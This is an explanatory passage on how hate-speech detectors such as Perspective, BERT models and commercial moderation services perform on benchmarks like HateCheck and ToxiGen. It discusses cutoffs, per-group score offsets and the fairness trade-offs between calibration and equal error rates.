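Perspective's overall accuracy was 77%, against 63% and 60% for the BERT models and 33% for SiftNinja. Because 69% of the sentences are hateful, a detector that flagged everything would be 69% accurate, which is better than both BERT models and only 8 points below Perspective. Section 1's invented comment site had the opposite problem, since attacks there were so rare that a detector could score high accuracy by never flagging anything.

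### The cutoffs hidden in the class weights

The BERT models also used a cutoff of 0.5, since each assigned the class with the higher probability. But the extra weight on hateful tweets in training pushed scores for hate upward, so a score of 0.5 did not correspond to a 50% chance that a tweet was hateful.

During training, a model pays a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label. Röttger and colleagues set the weights to balance the two classes, so the penalty for a hateful Davidson tweet counted about 16 times as much as the penalty for a harmless one. Suppose that a certain kind of tweet is hateful with probability *p*, and that hateful tweets have weight *w*. The output that keeps the total penalty lowest is then

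*w* × *p* ÷ (*w* × *p* + 1 − *p*).

Without extra weight, *w* is 1 and the best output is simply *p*. With extra weight, the output is higher than *p*, and it reaches 0.5 when

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *w*).

With a weight of 16, a well-trained model of this kind flags a tweet once the tweet has about a 6% chance of being hateful. The Founta model's weight was about 19, which lowers that threshold to 5%. Real models only approximate the ideal output, but the weighting also makes them flag tweets at lower probabilities.

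This is another form of the rule from section 1, *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). A weight of 16 has the same effect as treating a missed attack as 16 times as bad as a wrongful flag. Röttger and colleagues chose the weight because hateful tweets were scarce in the training data, which doesn't affect how bad each mistake is.

An earlier draft of HateCheck shows how much class weights can matter. It used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained on the same two sets of tweets, and described no class weights. The Davidson model caught 39% of the hateful sentences and wrongly flagged 31% of the harmless ones. The Founta model caught 40% and wrongly flagged 28%. In the final paper, the weighted BERT models caught far more of the hateful sentences (75.5% for Davidson and 65.5% for Founta) but also flagged far more of the harmless ones (64.0% and 51.5%).

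Models trained on these tweets appear to miss most hate in the draft but flag too much in the final paper. Yet the gap between the share of hateful sentences flagged and the share of harmless ones flagged grew by only about three percentage points in each case between the two versions. Lowering the cutoff would have roughly the same effect. Röttger and colleagues changed the weights and also used a larger model, which may account for some of the change.

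Perspective's scores may reflect an adjustment similar to the class balancing used for the BERT models. Class balancing trains a model as if half its data were hateful, and Jigsaw reportedly normalised its toxicity scores against a dataset that was half toxic. If Jigsaw did the same for identity attack, a score of 0.5 means something similar for Perspective and the BERT models. If not, 0.5 was not an equivalent cutoff for Perspective and the two BERT models.

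SiftNinja's rule is also a cutoff, but no other cutoff could have raised the share of hateful sentences it caught (9%), because the rule already counted "mild", the lowest grade of hate. SiftNinja flagged a larger share of the harmless sentences (13%) than of the hateful ones.

### Harmless sentences that resemble hate

The harmless sentences differ greatly in difficulty. The table gives the share of each kind that the detectors wrongly flagged.

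| Kind of harmless sentence | Perspective | BERT, Davidson | BERT, Founta | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 96% | 87% | 88% | 4% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 84% | 73% | 67% | 20% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 82% | 71% | 70% | 21% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 72% | 60% | 67% | 81% |
| Positive statements about a group | 46% | 78% | 47% | 0% |
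| Neutral statements about a group | 16% | 79% | 41% | 0% |
| Profanity without hate | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Perspective wrongly flagged 128 of the 133 sentences with negated hate. These sentences and the two kinds of counter-speech, which opposes hate and often quotes it, account for 389 of its 603 false positives. Its false positive rate on the other harmless sentences was about 30%.

Perspective did much better with neutral statements such as "We are a group of [group]". It flagged 16% of them, so the name of a group was usually not enough to trigger a flag. But it flagged 46% of positive statements such as "I love [group]", which also contain no hateful words. The reason is unclear, but the model may have associated any strong feeling about a group, positive or negative, with abuse.

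Perspective also wrongly flagged harmless sentences that involved no protected group, including all 16 containing "die", such as "I would rather die than own a car like that", and 23 of the 24 containing "kill". Both words are common in threats, and the model seems to have given them more weight than the rest of the sentence. Profanity caused few errors. Perspective flagged only 2 of 100 harmless sentences containing profanity, and it flagged every hateful one.

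The results for reclaimed slurs depended on the word. Perspective flagged all 19 sentences with the reclaimed form of the n-word and all 32 with either of two slurs for gay men, but only 3 of 15 with "queer" and 4 of 15 with "b*tch". Before using the sentences, Röttger and colleagues asked people they knew from the groups concerned whether the reclaimed uses were realistic, and those people agreed that they were.

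None of the four detectors could reliably tell a reclaimed slur from a hateful one. Perspective flagged 66% of the sentences that used slurs hatefully and 72% of those that reclaimed them. For SiftNinja, the figures were 50% and 81%. These figures don't prove that reclaiming a slur makes a flag more likely, because the reclaimed set contains only five well-known slurs, while the hateful set includes rarer ones that a model may not recognise. Still, a detector that relied on the word alone would produce much the same pattern.

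### Nearly equal accuracy for every group

Röttger and colleagues also compared the detectors' accuracy across the seven groups. They filled each of 421 templates with each of the seven group names in turn, so the sentences differed only in the group named. Perspective's accuracy ranged from 79.6% for Muslims to 80.8% for trans people and gay people, a difference of five sentences out of 421.

The research models' accuracy varied far more between groups than Perspective's did. In the draft, the DistilBERT model trained on the Founta tweets was 68% accurate for Black people and 25% for disabled people. Perspective's result rules out a gap of that size.

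It does not rule out bias, because the 421 sentences for each group mix hateful and harmless text. The sizes of the individual tests imply that 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. Suppose that a detector makes 82 mistakes for each of two groups, which is an accuracy of 80.5%:

| | Hateful sentences missed | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 of 325 | 82 of 96 | 80.5% |
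| Group B | 72 of 325 | 10 of 96 | 80.5% |

The detector flags 85% of the harmless sentences about group A and 10% of those about group B. It catches all the hate against A but misses 22% of the hate against B. Accuracy adds the two kinds of mistake together, so it doesn't show this difference. It is also a weak measure here because flagging all 421 sentences would give an accuracy of 77% for every group.

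Some evidence suggests that Perspective made different kinds of errors for different groups. On GPT-HateCheck, Jin and colleagues found that it caught 97% of the hateful sentences about Black people, and 16% of its flags were wrong. For disabled people, it caught only 55%, and 2% of its flags were wrong. They used different sentences from HateCheck's and a later version of Perspective, so the 2020 version may have behaved differently. They also reused 333 of HateCheck's templates to measure how much the score moves when only the group changes, which tests bias more directly than accuracy does.

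### How far the comparison goes

The comparison is fair to Perspective in several ways. HateCheck tested all four detectors on the same sentences, with the same well-checked labels, and used the Perspective attribute that matches its definition of hate. On these sentences and at these cutoffs, Perspective made fewer errors of both kinds than the Davidson model. It wrongly flagged about as many harmless sentences as the Founta model (603 against 600) but missed 616 fewer hateful ones, which is good evidence that Perspective was the better of the two at that false positive rate.

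But hardly anyone would run a moderation system that wrongly flags half of these harmless sentences, and the detectors' order could change at a stricter cutoff. By the method from section 1, Perspective's AUC could be between 0.895 × 0.482 = 0.43 and 1 − 0.105 × 0.518 = 0.95, and the Founta model's between 0.32 and 0.82. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from these results alone which detector ranks hateful sentences better overall. Perspective and SiftNinja are even harder to compare, because Perspective missed far fewer hateful sentences but SiftNinja wrongly flagged far fewer harmless ones.

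The training data also explains part of the result. Although the two BERT models had the same design, the Davidson model wrongly flagged 79% of neutral statements about groups and the Founta model 41%. Davidson and colleagues collected their tweets using a list of hateful terms, and crowd workers labelled 77% of them offensive and only 17% neither offensive nor hateful. Röttger and colleagues treated both classes as harmless, so the model's training data included plenty of swearing labelled harmless but probably little ordinary talk about minorities. In the Founta data, 54% of the tweets were labelled normal.

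Jigsaw, by contrast, had spent several years adding harmless text about identity groups to the training data of its toxicity model. If it did the same for identity attack, Perspective had an advantage on neutral statements that came from its training data rather than its design. The two research models it was compared with were trained on old collections of tweets, and a research classifier with better data might have done much better, or failed on different sentences.

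*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), a study that Jigsaw commissioned, extended HateCheck's approach to ten more languages. Perspective's identity-attack score, again with a 50% cutoff, did about as well as a newer research classifier in German and worse in Italian and Portuguese.

A newspaper can't use the 51.8% false positive rate to estimate how many of its readers' harmless comments Perspective would flag. Röttger and colleagues chose HateCheck's harmless sentences because detectors were likely to get them wrong, whereas most harmless comments, such as those about football or house prices, look nothing like hate. They warn that HateCheck is better at finding weaknesses than at demonstrating strengths. If the error rates did carry over to a site where one comment in ten was an attack, about 84% of flags would be wrong.

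Suppose a site has 10,000 harmless comments, of which 200 are counter-speech, reclaimed slurs or other sentences like those in HateCheck. A detector that wrongly flags 52% of those 200 and 1% of the rest makes 104 + 98 = 202 wrongful flags. Its overall false positive rate is only about 2%, but about half of the wrongful flags fall on the 200 comments that resemble HateCheck's. Many of the people who wrote them would belong to the groups the detector is supposed to protect, or would be defending those groups.

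The recall of 89.5% may not hold for real comments either, because HateCheck's hateful sentences are short and mostly explicit. Real abuse can depend on an earlier comment or a shared reference, and Röttger and colleagues deliberately left out such cases.

Hao (2021), in *Why AI Still Sucks At Moderating Hate Speech*, describes Perspective as "overly tough" and SiftNinja as overly lenient. For Perspective, that description depends partly on the 50% cutoff. Vasserman told Hao that leaving the final decision to human moderators addresses these weaknesses. Hao objects that large platforms have too many comments for people to decide on each one, and adds that Jigsaw was working on a feature to automatically remove content the model classified as hateful with high confidence and send borderline cases to people.

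Whether such a feature would be safe for counter-speech depends on how far above 0.5 the wrongly flagged sentences scored. A reply that quotes a slur to condemn it would go to a moderator if it scored 0.55, but might be removed without review if it scored 0.95. Both count as the same error in HateCheck's accuracy figures.

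## How the score shifts when only the group named changes

HateCheck's results are yes-or-no at a cutoff of 0.5, so they don't measure how much the group named changes a score. If "I hate immigrants" scored 0.70 and "I hate Muslims" scored 0.95, both would count as correct in HateCheck, but a client with a cutoff of 0.8 would flag only the second. Jin and colleagues measured such differences by comparing scores for sentences that differed only in the group named.

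### Calculating a group's offset

The analysis used the HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, except those containing slurs for a particular group, since one slur may be more hateful than another. That left 333 templates and 2,331 sentences. For each template, a group's difference is its score minus the median of the seven groups' scores. The group's offset is the average of these differences over the 333 templates.

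Suppose that the sentences from one template score 0.46 for disabled people, 0.50 for women, 0.54 for immigrants, 0.60 for trans people, 0.63 for Muslims, 0.69 for gay people and 0.74 for Black people. The median is 0.60, so this template contributes −0.14 to the average for disabled people and +0.14 to the average for Black people.

Jin and colleagues assume that the score should be the same whichever group the sentence names. That assumption is reasonable for "I hate [group]" but less obviously so for HateCheck's "I'd rather die than date [group]", which a gay man might say about women without hating them.

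They calculated offsets for Perspective's identity-attack score and four other models. HateBERT is a BERT model trained further on more than a million posts from banned Reddit communities. ToxDect-roberta was trained on the Founta tweets, with some labels corrected to make it less sensitive to swear words, group names and African American English. The other two are the versions of Llama Guard 3 with one billion and eight billion parameters.

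All five models had positive offsets for gay people, Black people and Muslims, and negative offsets for women and disabled people. ToxDect-roberta had the largest offset, +0.339 for Black people, although its developers designed it to reduce this kind of bias. The positive offsets are consistent with what Dixon and colleagues found in Jigsaw's early toxicity models, which had learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. The negative offsets may have the opposite cause, if the word "women" appeared mostly in ordinary sentences in the training data.

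An offset is relative, so we can't use it to tell whether the scores for Black people are too high or those for women too low. It also averages over hateful and harmless sentences, most of them hateful. HateCheck has only 96 harmless templates that name all seven groups, so at least 237 of the 333 templates must be hateful.

### Which groups' attackers the detectors miss

An offset matters in practice if it moves texts across the cutoff. To test whether it does, Jin and colleagues used GPT-HateCheck, whose sentences are more varied than HateCheck's templates.

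To build the collection, Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024, *GPT-HateCheck*) asked GPT-3.5 for 40 messages for each combination of group and kind of sentence. They then used a second language model to filter out messages that did not fit their label or intended kind, which left 4,731 of the 5,874. Crowd workers rated the messages about trans people and those about no protected group, and agreed with the hateful or harmless label for about 93% of those that had passed the filter. They did not rate the messages about the other six groups.

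GPT-3.5's hateful messages often contain no slurs or swearing. One that HateBERT missed reads "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure." HateBERT was less accurate on GPT-HateCheck than on HateCheck for 10 of the 13 kinds of hateful sentence, but more accurate for 7 of the 11 harmless kinds. Hate therefore seems harder to detect in GPT-HateCheck, the newer collection, and false positives seem easier to avoid.

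The table gives Perspective's precision and recall on these messages, and the recall of the other models.

| Group | Perspective, precision | Perspective, recall | HateBERT, recall | ToxDect-roberta, recall | Llama Guard 3 small, recall | Llama Guard 3 large, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Trans people | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
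| Gay people | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Disabled people | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Muslims | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Immigrants | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

ToxDect-roberta's recall varied even more between groups than Perspective's. The large Llama Guard model had the highest recall for every group except immigrants, though it needs about 30 gigabytes of graphics memory to run.

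Perspective also wrongly flags more harmless messages about the groups it protects best. For every 100 hateful messages about Black people, it caught 97 and missed 3. Its precision was 0.84, so about 18.5 wrongful flags accompanied the 97 correct ones, making 21.5 mistakes in all. Its accuracy on messages about Black people was 87.9% (Section 1), so those mistakes were 12.1% of the total, which must be about 178 messages. Of these, 78 were harmless, and Perspective flagged 18.5 of them, a false positive rate of about 24%. The same calculation for disabled people gives about 2%.

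The group's name may not be the only reason the scores differ, because GPT-3.5 wrote different things about different groups. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o label the main emotion in each message. Perspective correctly classified 86% of the messages expressing disgust, but only 71% of those expressing disapproval and 66% of those expressing fear. It also did worse on harmless messages with negative emotions (83%) than on those with positive ones (95%), so it is more likely to wrongly flag people who object to hate. But emotion can't explain the gap between Muslims and immigrants. Anger and fear dominated the hateful messages about both groups, yet recall was 0.95 for one and 0.58 for the other.

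They also rated how warm and how competent each message made the group appear, using two scales from social psychology. Perspective was more accurate on clusters of messages that lay further from the neutral point. The average ratings for hate against women and disabled people lie 1.69 and 1.73 from that point, compared with 1.57 to 1.66 for the other groups, so by that pattern it should have been the easiest to catch. These are only averages, but they don't suggest that milder stereotypes caused the low recall.

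### Subtracting the offset is a change of cutoff

Jin and colleagues then subtracted each group's offset from the scores of the messages about that group. Let *s* be a message's score and *b* the offset of the group it concerns. With a cutoff of 0.5, the corrected detector flags the message when

*s* − *b* ≥ 0.5, which is the same as *s* ≥ 0.5 + *b*.

In their example, a message about Muslims scores 0.65 and the model's offset for Muslims is +0.13. The corrected score is 0.52, which is above the cutoff of 0.5, so the detector still flags the message. Keeping the score at 0.65 and raising the cutoff for messages about Muslims to 0.63 would give the same result. For a group with an offset of −0.13, the cutoff would fall to 0.37.

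The correction moves the scores of all messages about a group by the same amount. This changes how those scores compare with the scores of messages about other groups, but the order and the AUC within the group stay the same. The correction therefore can't make the detector better at telling hateful messages about a group from harmless ones about the same group.

To summarise the effect, Jin and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

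F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

It is 1 for a perfect detector and lies closer to the lower of the two values. The table gives Perspective's results before and after the correction.

| Group | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.76 → 0.86 |
| Trans people | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.82 | 0.91 → 0.90 |
| Gay people | 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.95 → 0.86 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
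| Black people | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.97 → 0.84 | 0.90 → 0.87 |
| Disabled people | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.55 → 0.75 | 0.71 → 0.84 |
| Muslims | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Immigrants | 0.99 → 0.97 | 0.58 → 0.69 | 0.73 → 0.81 |
| Average | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0.84 → 0.88 |

The gap in recall between attacks on Black people and attacks on disabled people shrank from 42 percentage points to 9. The false positive rates also moved closer together, from about 24% and 2% to about 13% and 5%. The offsets came from HateCheck's templates and the test used different sentences, so this is good evidence that the group's name caused much of the original gap. Recall still ranged from 0.69 for immigrants to 0.94 for Muslims, so something else must explain the remaining differences.

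The rise in average F1 is weaker evidence for giving every group its own cutoff. F1 fell for trans, gay and Black people and rose by only 0.01 for Muslims. Almost all of the gain came from lower cutoffs for women, disabled people and immigrants. A client who lowered those three and left the rest at 0.5 would have had an average F1 of 0.89, slightly better than the full correction, but with a wider gap in recall. Average precision was already 0.95, so a lower cutoff for everyone might also have raised F1, though with more wrongful flags for people writing about Black people. Jin and colleagues call their method naive and don't claim it works in general.

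The correction made hardly any difference to ToxDect-roberta or Llama Guard 3, whose scores are almost all close to 0 or 1. Even a large shift in the cutoff between those extremes reclassifies few messages. ToxDect-roberta's offset for Black people raised its cutoff from 0.5 to about 0.84, but its recall stayed at 0.96 and its precision rose only from 0.70 to 0.72.

For a model whose scores cluster near 0 and 1, an average offset of +0.34 suggests that naming Black people pushed roughly a third of the templates from near 0 to near 1, rather than raising every score by 0.34. Subtracting 0.34 from a score of 1 leaves 0.66, still above 0.5, so the mistake remains. HateBERT's scores are more spread out, and its recall for disabled people rose from 0.61 to 0.73.

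### Why HateCheck showed almost no gap

Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective was about 80% accurate for every group. Jin and colleagues tested it later, but the two results could be compatible even if the model did not change between the tests.

HateCheck's blunt sentences probably score so high that an offset rarely matters at a cutoff of 0.5. An offset of −0.15 would lower a sentence from 0.90 to 0.75, which the detector still catches, but it would lower a less explicit sentence from 0.60 to 0.45, which the detector misses. GPT-HateCheck has more of these less explicit sentences, so the same offset would cause more misses there.

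The comparison between groups also depends on the measure used. HateCheck used accuracy, which may hardly change when an offset reduces missed attacks but adds wrongful flags. Recall does change in that case, and it still varies between groups in some newer detectors. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) found such a difference for hate against women in two of four language models.

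### Should each group have its own cutoff?

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give a general argument for separate cutoffs. They propose a standard called equalised odds, which requires recall and the false positive rate to each be equal across groups. For hate speech, this means that hateful texts are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they attack, and harmless texts are equally likely to be flagged whichever group they mention.

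The standard doesn't require the detector to flag the same share of texts about every group, so it allows for one group receiving more hate than another. A perfect detector satisfies it. Hardt and colleagues also reject the idea that a model becomes fair by ignoring group membership, because other features can reveal the group.

Their weaker standard, equal opportunity, applies only to the cases that deserve the favourable decision. In lending these are the people who would repay, and in moderation they are the harmless comments, so the false positive rate must be the same for every group. Setting a separate cutoff for each group can achieve this. A client who cared more about the targets of hate could instead set the cutoffs to equalise recall.

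Equalising both rates is harder, and may require some randomness. Suppose that the best available cutoff for group B gives a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%. The detector works better for group A, where one cutoff gives 98% and 14%. To match B's rates, the client could flag a random five in seven of the texts about A that score above that cutoff, since 98% × 5/7 = 70% and 14% × 5/7 = 10%. The client would then knowingly ignore the other two in seven, most of which may be hateful, without helping anyone in group B.

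Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in holding every group to the performance of the worst-served one, because it gives the decision-maker a reason to improve the model for that group. The argument is weaker for Perspective, because its clients choose the cutoffs but only Jigsaw can retrain the model. A newspaper that let through more hate against group A would hurt its own readers to put pressure on Jigsaw.

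The client must also work out first which group a comment is about, a practical obstacle mentioned in section 2. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (2024) treats finding the target as a necessary step before judging toxicity, and allows a post to have several targets. A comment about Muslim women would have two cutoffs, one raised and one lowered, and the client would need a rule for choosing between them.

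*Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) suggests that a deployed system could find the target with rules, word lists or a trained model, but its experiments use human labels. Jin and colleagues likewise knew which group each message concerned. A live system would sometimes misidentify the group or miss a target the writer never named, as in "go back to where you came from", so the gain from separate cutoffs would probably be smaller than in Jin and colleagues' test.

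Another objection is that separate cutoffs treat speakers unequally. With a cutoff of 0.37 for disabled people and 0.63 for Muslims, a comment scoring 0.5 would count as an attack if it were about disabled people but not if it were about Muslims. But if the model gives the same remark a lower score when it names disabled people, a single cutoff already treats speakers unequally, and separate cutoffs correct for that. The objection is much stronger if the score is calibrated for each group, because a score of 0.5 then means the same probability of hate for both groups.

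### When some groups receive more hate than others

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration usually conflicts with equal treatment of hateful and harmless cases. They set three conditions, which for hate speech would be these:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
- Harmless texts have the same average score in every group.
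- Hateful texts have the same average score in every group.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. It can approximately meet them only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

An invented example shows the conflict. A site has 1,000 comments about each of two groups, and its detector gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.1. The scores are calibrated for each group, so 80% of comments scoring 0.8 are hateful, as are 10% of those scoring 0.1. The site uses a cutoff of 0.5.

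| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments scoring 0.8 | 300, of which 240 hateful | 50, of which 40 hateful |
| Comments scoring 0.1 | 700, of which 70 hateful | 950, of which 95 hateful |
| Base rate | 310 ÷ 1,000 = 31% | 135 ÷ 1,000 = 13.5% |
| Precision | 240 ÷ 300 = 80% | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% |
| Recall | 240 ÷ 310 = 77% | 40 ÷ 135 = 30% |
| False positive rate | 60 ÷ 690 = 8.7% | 10 ÷ 865 = 1.2% |

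A score means the same thing for both groups, yet the site misses most of the hate against B and flags harmless comments about A roughly seven times as often as harmless comments about B. To raise recall for B to 77%, the site would have to flag about two thirds of the comments about B that score 0.1, chosen at random. That would catch about 64 more hateful comments but also flag about 580 more harmless ones.

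Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived a formula that links the rates in the table. If *p* is the base rate, then

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall.

The formula follows from counting comments. Correctly flagged attacks make up *p* × recall of all comments. Multiplying by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the share of all comments that are wrongly flagged, and dividing that by 1 − *p* gives the false positive rate, the share of harmless comments that are flagged. For group A, this is 0.31 ÷ 0.69 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8 × 0.774 = 0.087, as in the table. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect or the detector catches no attacks.

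Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims could be true because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Chouldechova found that the error rates were also unequal at the higher cutoff that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

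*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies scores that are calibrated for each group and still lead to decisions with equal error rates. This doesn't contradict Chouldechova's formula, because precision above a cutoff can differ between groups even when the score is calibrated. But decisions that equalise error rates generally differ from those that would minimise the expected loss from mistakes.

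Differences in how often the messages were hateful do not explain Perspective's results on GPT-HateCheck. The earlier calculation implies that about 56% of the messages about Black people were hateful, compared with about 64% of those about disabled people. A calibrated score would therefore normally have higher recall and a higher false positive rate for messages about disabled people, but Perspective had higher rates of both for messages about Black people. Its precision was also 0.84 for messages about Black people and 0.98 for those about disabled people, so a flagged message was more likely to be hateful if it was about disabled people.

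In real comment sections, such as those in the Civil Comments data, base rates can differ much more. A client would then have to choose which rates to equalise, even with a well-calibrated detector. If moderators check every flag, equal precision may be a sensible aim, since the share of checking time wasted on false flags would be the same for each group. If the site deletes flagged comments automatically, equal precision could mean, as in the invented example, that it deletes harmless comments about one group seven times as often as harmless comments about another.

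## An audit of five commercial moderation services

HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck consist of short sentences, most of which name the group they are about. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested Perspective on larger and more varied datasets, alongside four commercial rivals: Amazon Comprehend, Google Cloud's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and OpenAI's moderation service. They sent the five services more than five million queries between March and August 2024. (David Hartmann also led the 2026 survey of how researchers use Perspective.)

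The texts came from four datasets:

- Civil Comments, the archive of news-site comments that Jigsaw had crowd workers label, supplied 50,000 texts.
- HateXplain supplied 14,000. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, used a list of offensive words to find posts on the social networks Twitter and Gab, and three crowd workers classed each post as hateful, offensive or normal.
- The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which comes from *Social Bias Frames* (2019), supplied 33,000 social media posts.
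- ToxiGen supplied 7,800 statements about minority groups. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, generated them with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

Hartmann and colleagues write that half of the texts in each dataset were hateful. They compared results for eight groups: women and Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ and Muslim people.

### Which score and which cutoff

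Each service returns scores for several categories. The auditors chose the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. For Perspective, they list six candidates (toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, threat and profanity) but don't specify which ones they used for each dataset. Their Perspective results therefore don't show how the identity-attack score performs on its own.

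The highest of several scores is never lower than any one of them. If identity attack was among the chosen attributes, using its score alone at the same cutoff would have missed at least as much hate and wrongly flagged no more harmless texts.

The paper doesn't state a cutoff for its main results. It gives a cutoff of 0.5 for a later analysis of individual words, and the table for that analysis repeats the error rates from the main results, so the auditors probably used 0.5 throughout. Jigsaw recommended 0.7 to 0.9 for research, and a cutoff that high would have missed at least as much hate.

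### Hate without hateful words

Implicit hate conveys contempt for a group without slurs, swearing or openly hateful language, often through stereotypes or irony. One ToxiGen statement describes people as having "been bred to be good at sports and entertainment" but little else, without using any word that is offensive on its own.

Hartvigsen and colleagues produced such statements by showing GPT-3 examples of implicit hate from Reddit and hate forums and having it write more. For the harmless half, the examples were neutral sentences about the same groups from blogs and news articles. The collection has 274,186 statements about 13 groups, and 98.2% of them contain no profanity or slurs. A detector that relies on offensive words will therefore miss most of the hateful statements, and one that relies on group names will also flag the harmless ones.

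The table gives the results for ToxiGen.

| Service | AUC | Hateful statements missed | Harmless statements wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 87.2% | figures conflict | figures conflict |
| Perspective | 82.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| Amazon | 79.2% | 51.9% | 7.2% |
| Microsoft | 67.0% | 63.9% | 16.4% |
| Google Cloud | 65.0% | 35.5% | 39.1% |

On a balanced dataset, accuracy equals 100% minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. For Perspective that gives 61.7%, and the paper reports 61.6%. The error rates for Amazon, Microsoft and Google Cloud are also consistent with their reported accuracy.

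OpenAI's figures are inconsistent with each other. The paper reports that OpenAI missed 33.2% of the hate and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless statements, which would make it 80.6% accurate, but it gives an accuracy of 70.3%. *Watching the Watchers*, a 2024 pilot study by Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, reports the same two figures in the opposite columns, with one decimal point moved: 56.0% missed and 33.2% wrongly flagged. Those figures don't match an accuracy of 70.3% either, but 56.0% missed and 3.32% wrongly flagged would. OpenAI's service therefore probably missed more than half of the implicit hate, and the published figure of one third is probably a copying error.

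Perspective had the second-best AUC of the five services but missed the most hate. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective and Microsoft handle implicit hate worst, but the two services failed in different ways. Microsoft's scores separated hateful statements from harmless ones poorly. Perspective's scores separated them fairly well, but most hateful statements scored below the cutoff.

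### What a lower cutoff could recover

Take 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless statements with Perspective's error rates. The service flags 246 of the hateful ones and 12 of the harmless ones. There are a million ways to pair a hateful statement with a harmless one, and they divide as follows:

| Hateful statement | Harmless statement | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | 246 × 988 = 243,048 |
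| Not flagged | Flagged | 754 × 12 = 9,048 |
| Flagged | Flagged | 246 × 12 = 2,952 |
| Not flagged | Not flagged | 754 × 988 = 744,952 |

An AUC of 82.9% means that the hateful statement scores higher in 829,000 pairs. The first row accounts for 243,048 of these and the third for at most 2,952, so nearly all the rest must come from the last row, where Perspective flagged neither statement. The hateful statement scores higher in 78% to 79% of that row's pairs. Perspective gave most of the missed hate higher scores than most of the harmless statements, but a cutoff of 0.5 discards that difference.

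The paper reports no error rates at lower cutoffs, but a simple model gives a rough idea of them. Suppose that the hateful and the harmless scores, after some rescaling, form two bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(*d* ÷ √2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.829 gives *d* ≈ 1.34. A cutoff that flags a share *f* of the harmless statements then has a recall of Φ(*d* + Φ⁻¹(*f*)).

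| Harmless statements wrongly flagged | Hateful statements caught (estimate) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 40% | 86% |

The model is only approximate. At Perspective's false positive rate of 1.2%, it predicts a recall of 18%, but the actual recall was 24.6%. Still, it suggests that lowering the cutoff would more than double the hate caught if a client accepted a false positive rate of 10%. At Amazon's false positive rate of 7.2%, Perspective would catch about 45% of the hate, close to Amazon's 48%. So most of Amazon's apparent lead on implicit hate may come from the choice of cutoff.

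By the same estimate, no cutoff would make Perspective more than about 75% accurate on ToxiGen, and a cutoff low enough to catch the last quarter of the hate would also flag well over a quarter of the harmless statements. Those statements are about minority groups, so the wrongful flags would affect people who write about those groups.

### Why one cutoff does not suit all four datasets

A client who saw only the ToxiGen results would lower the cutoff. Perspective's results on the other datasets show the difficulty with that.

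| Dataset | AUC | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 97.2% | 20.9% | 3.3% |
| ToxiGen | 82.9% | 75.4% | 1.2% |
| SBIC | 73.9% | 55% | 21.8% |
| HateXplain | 70.2% | 20.6% | 42.3% |

On HateXplain, Perspective wrongly flagged 42.3% of the harmless posts, and on ToxiGen it missed 75.4% of the hateful text. A lower cutoff would flag at least as many harmless posts in HateXplain, and a higher one would miss at least as much hateful text in ToxiGen. On SBIC both error rates are high, and changing the cutoff cannot lower both.

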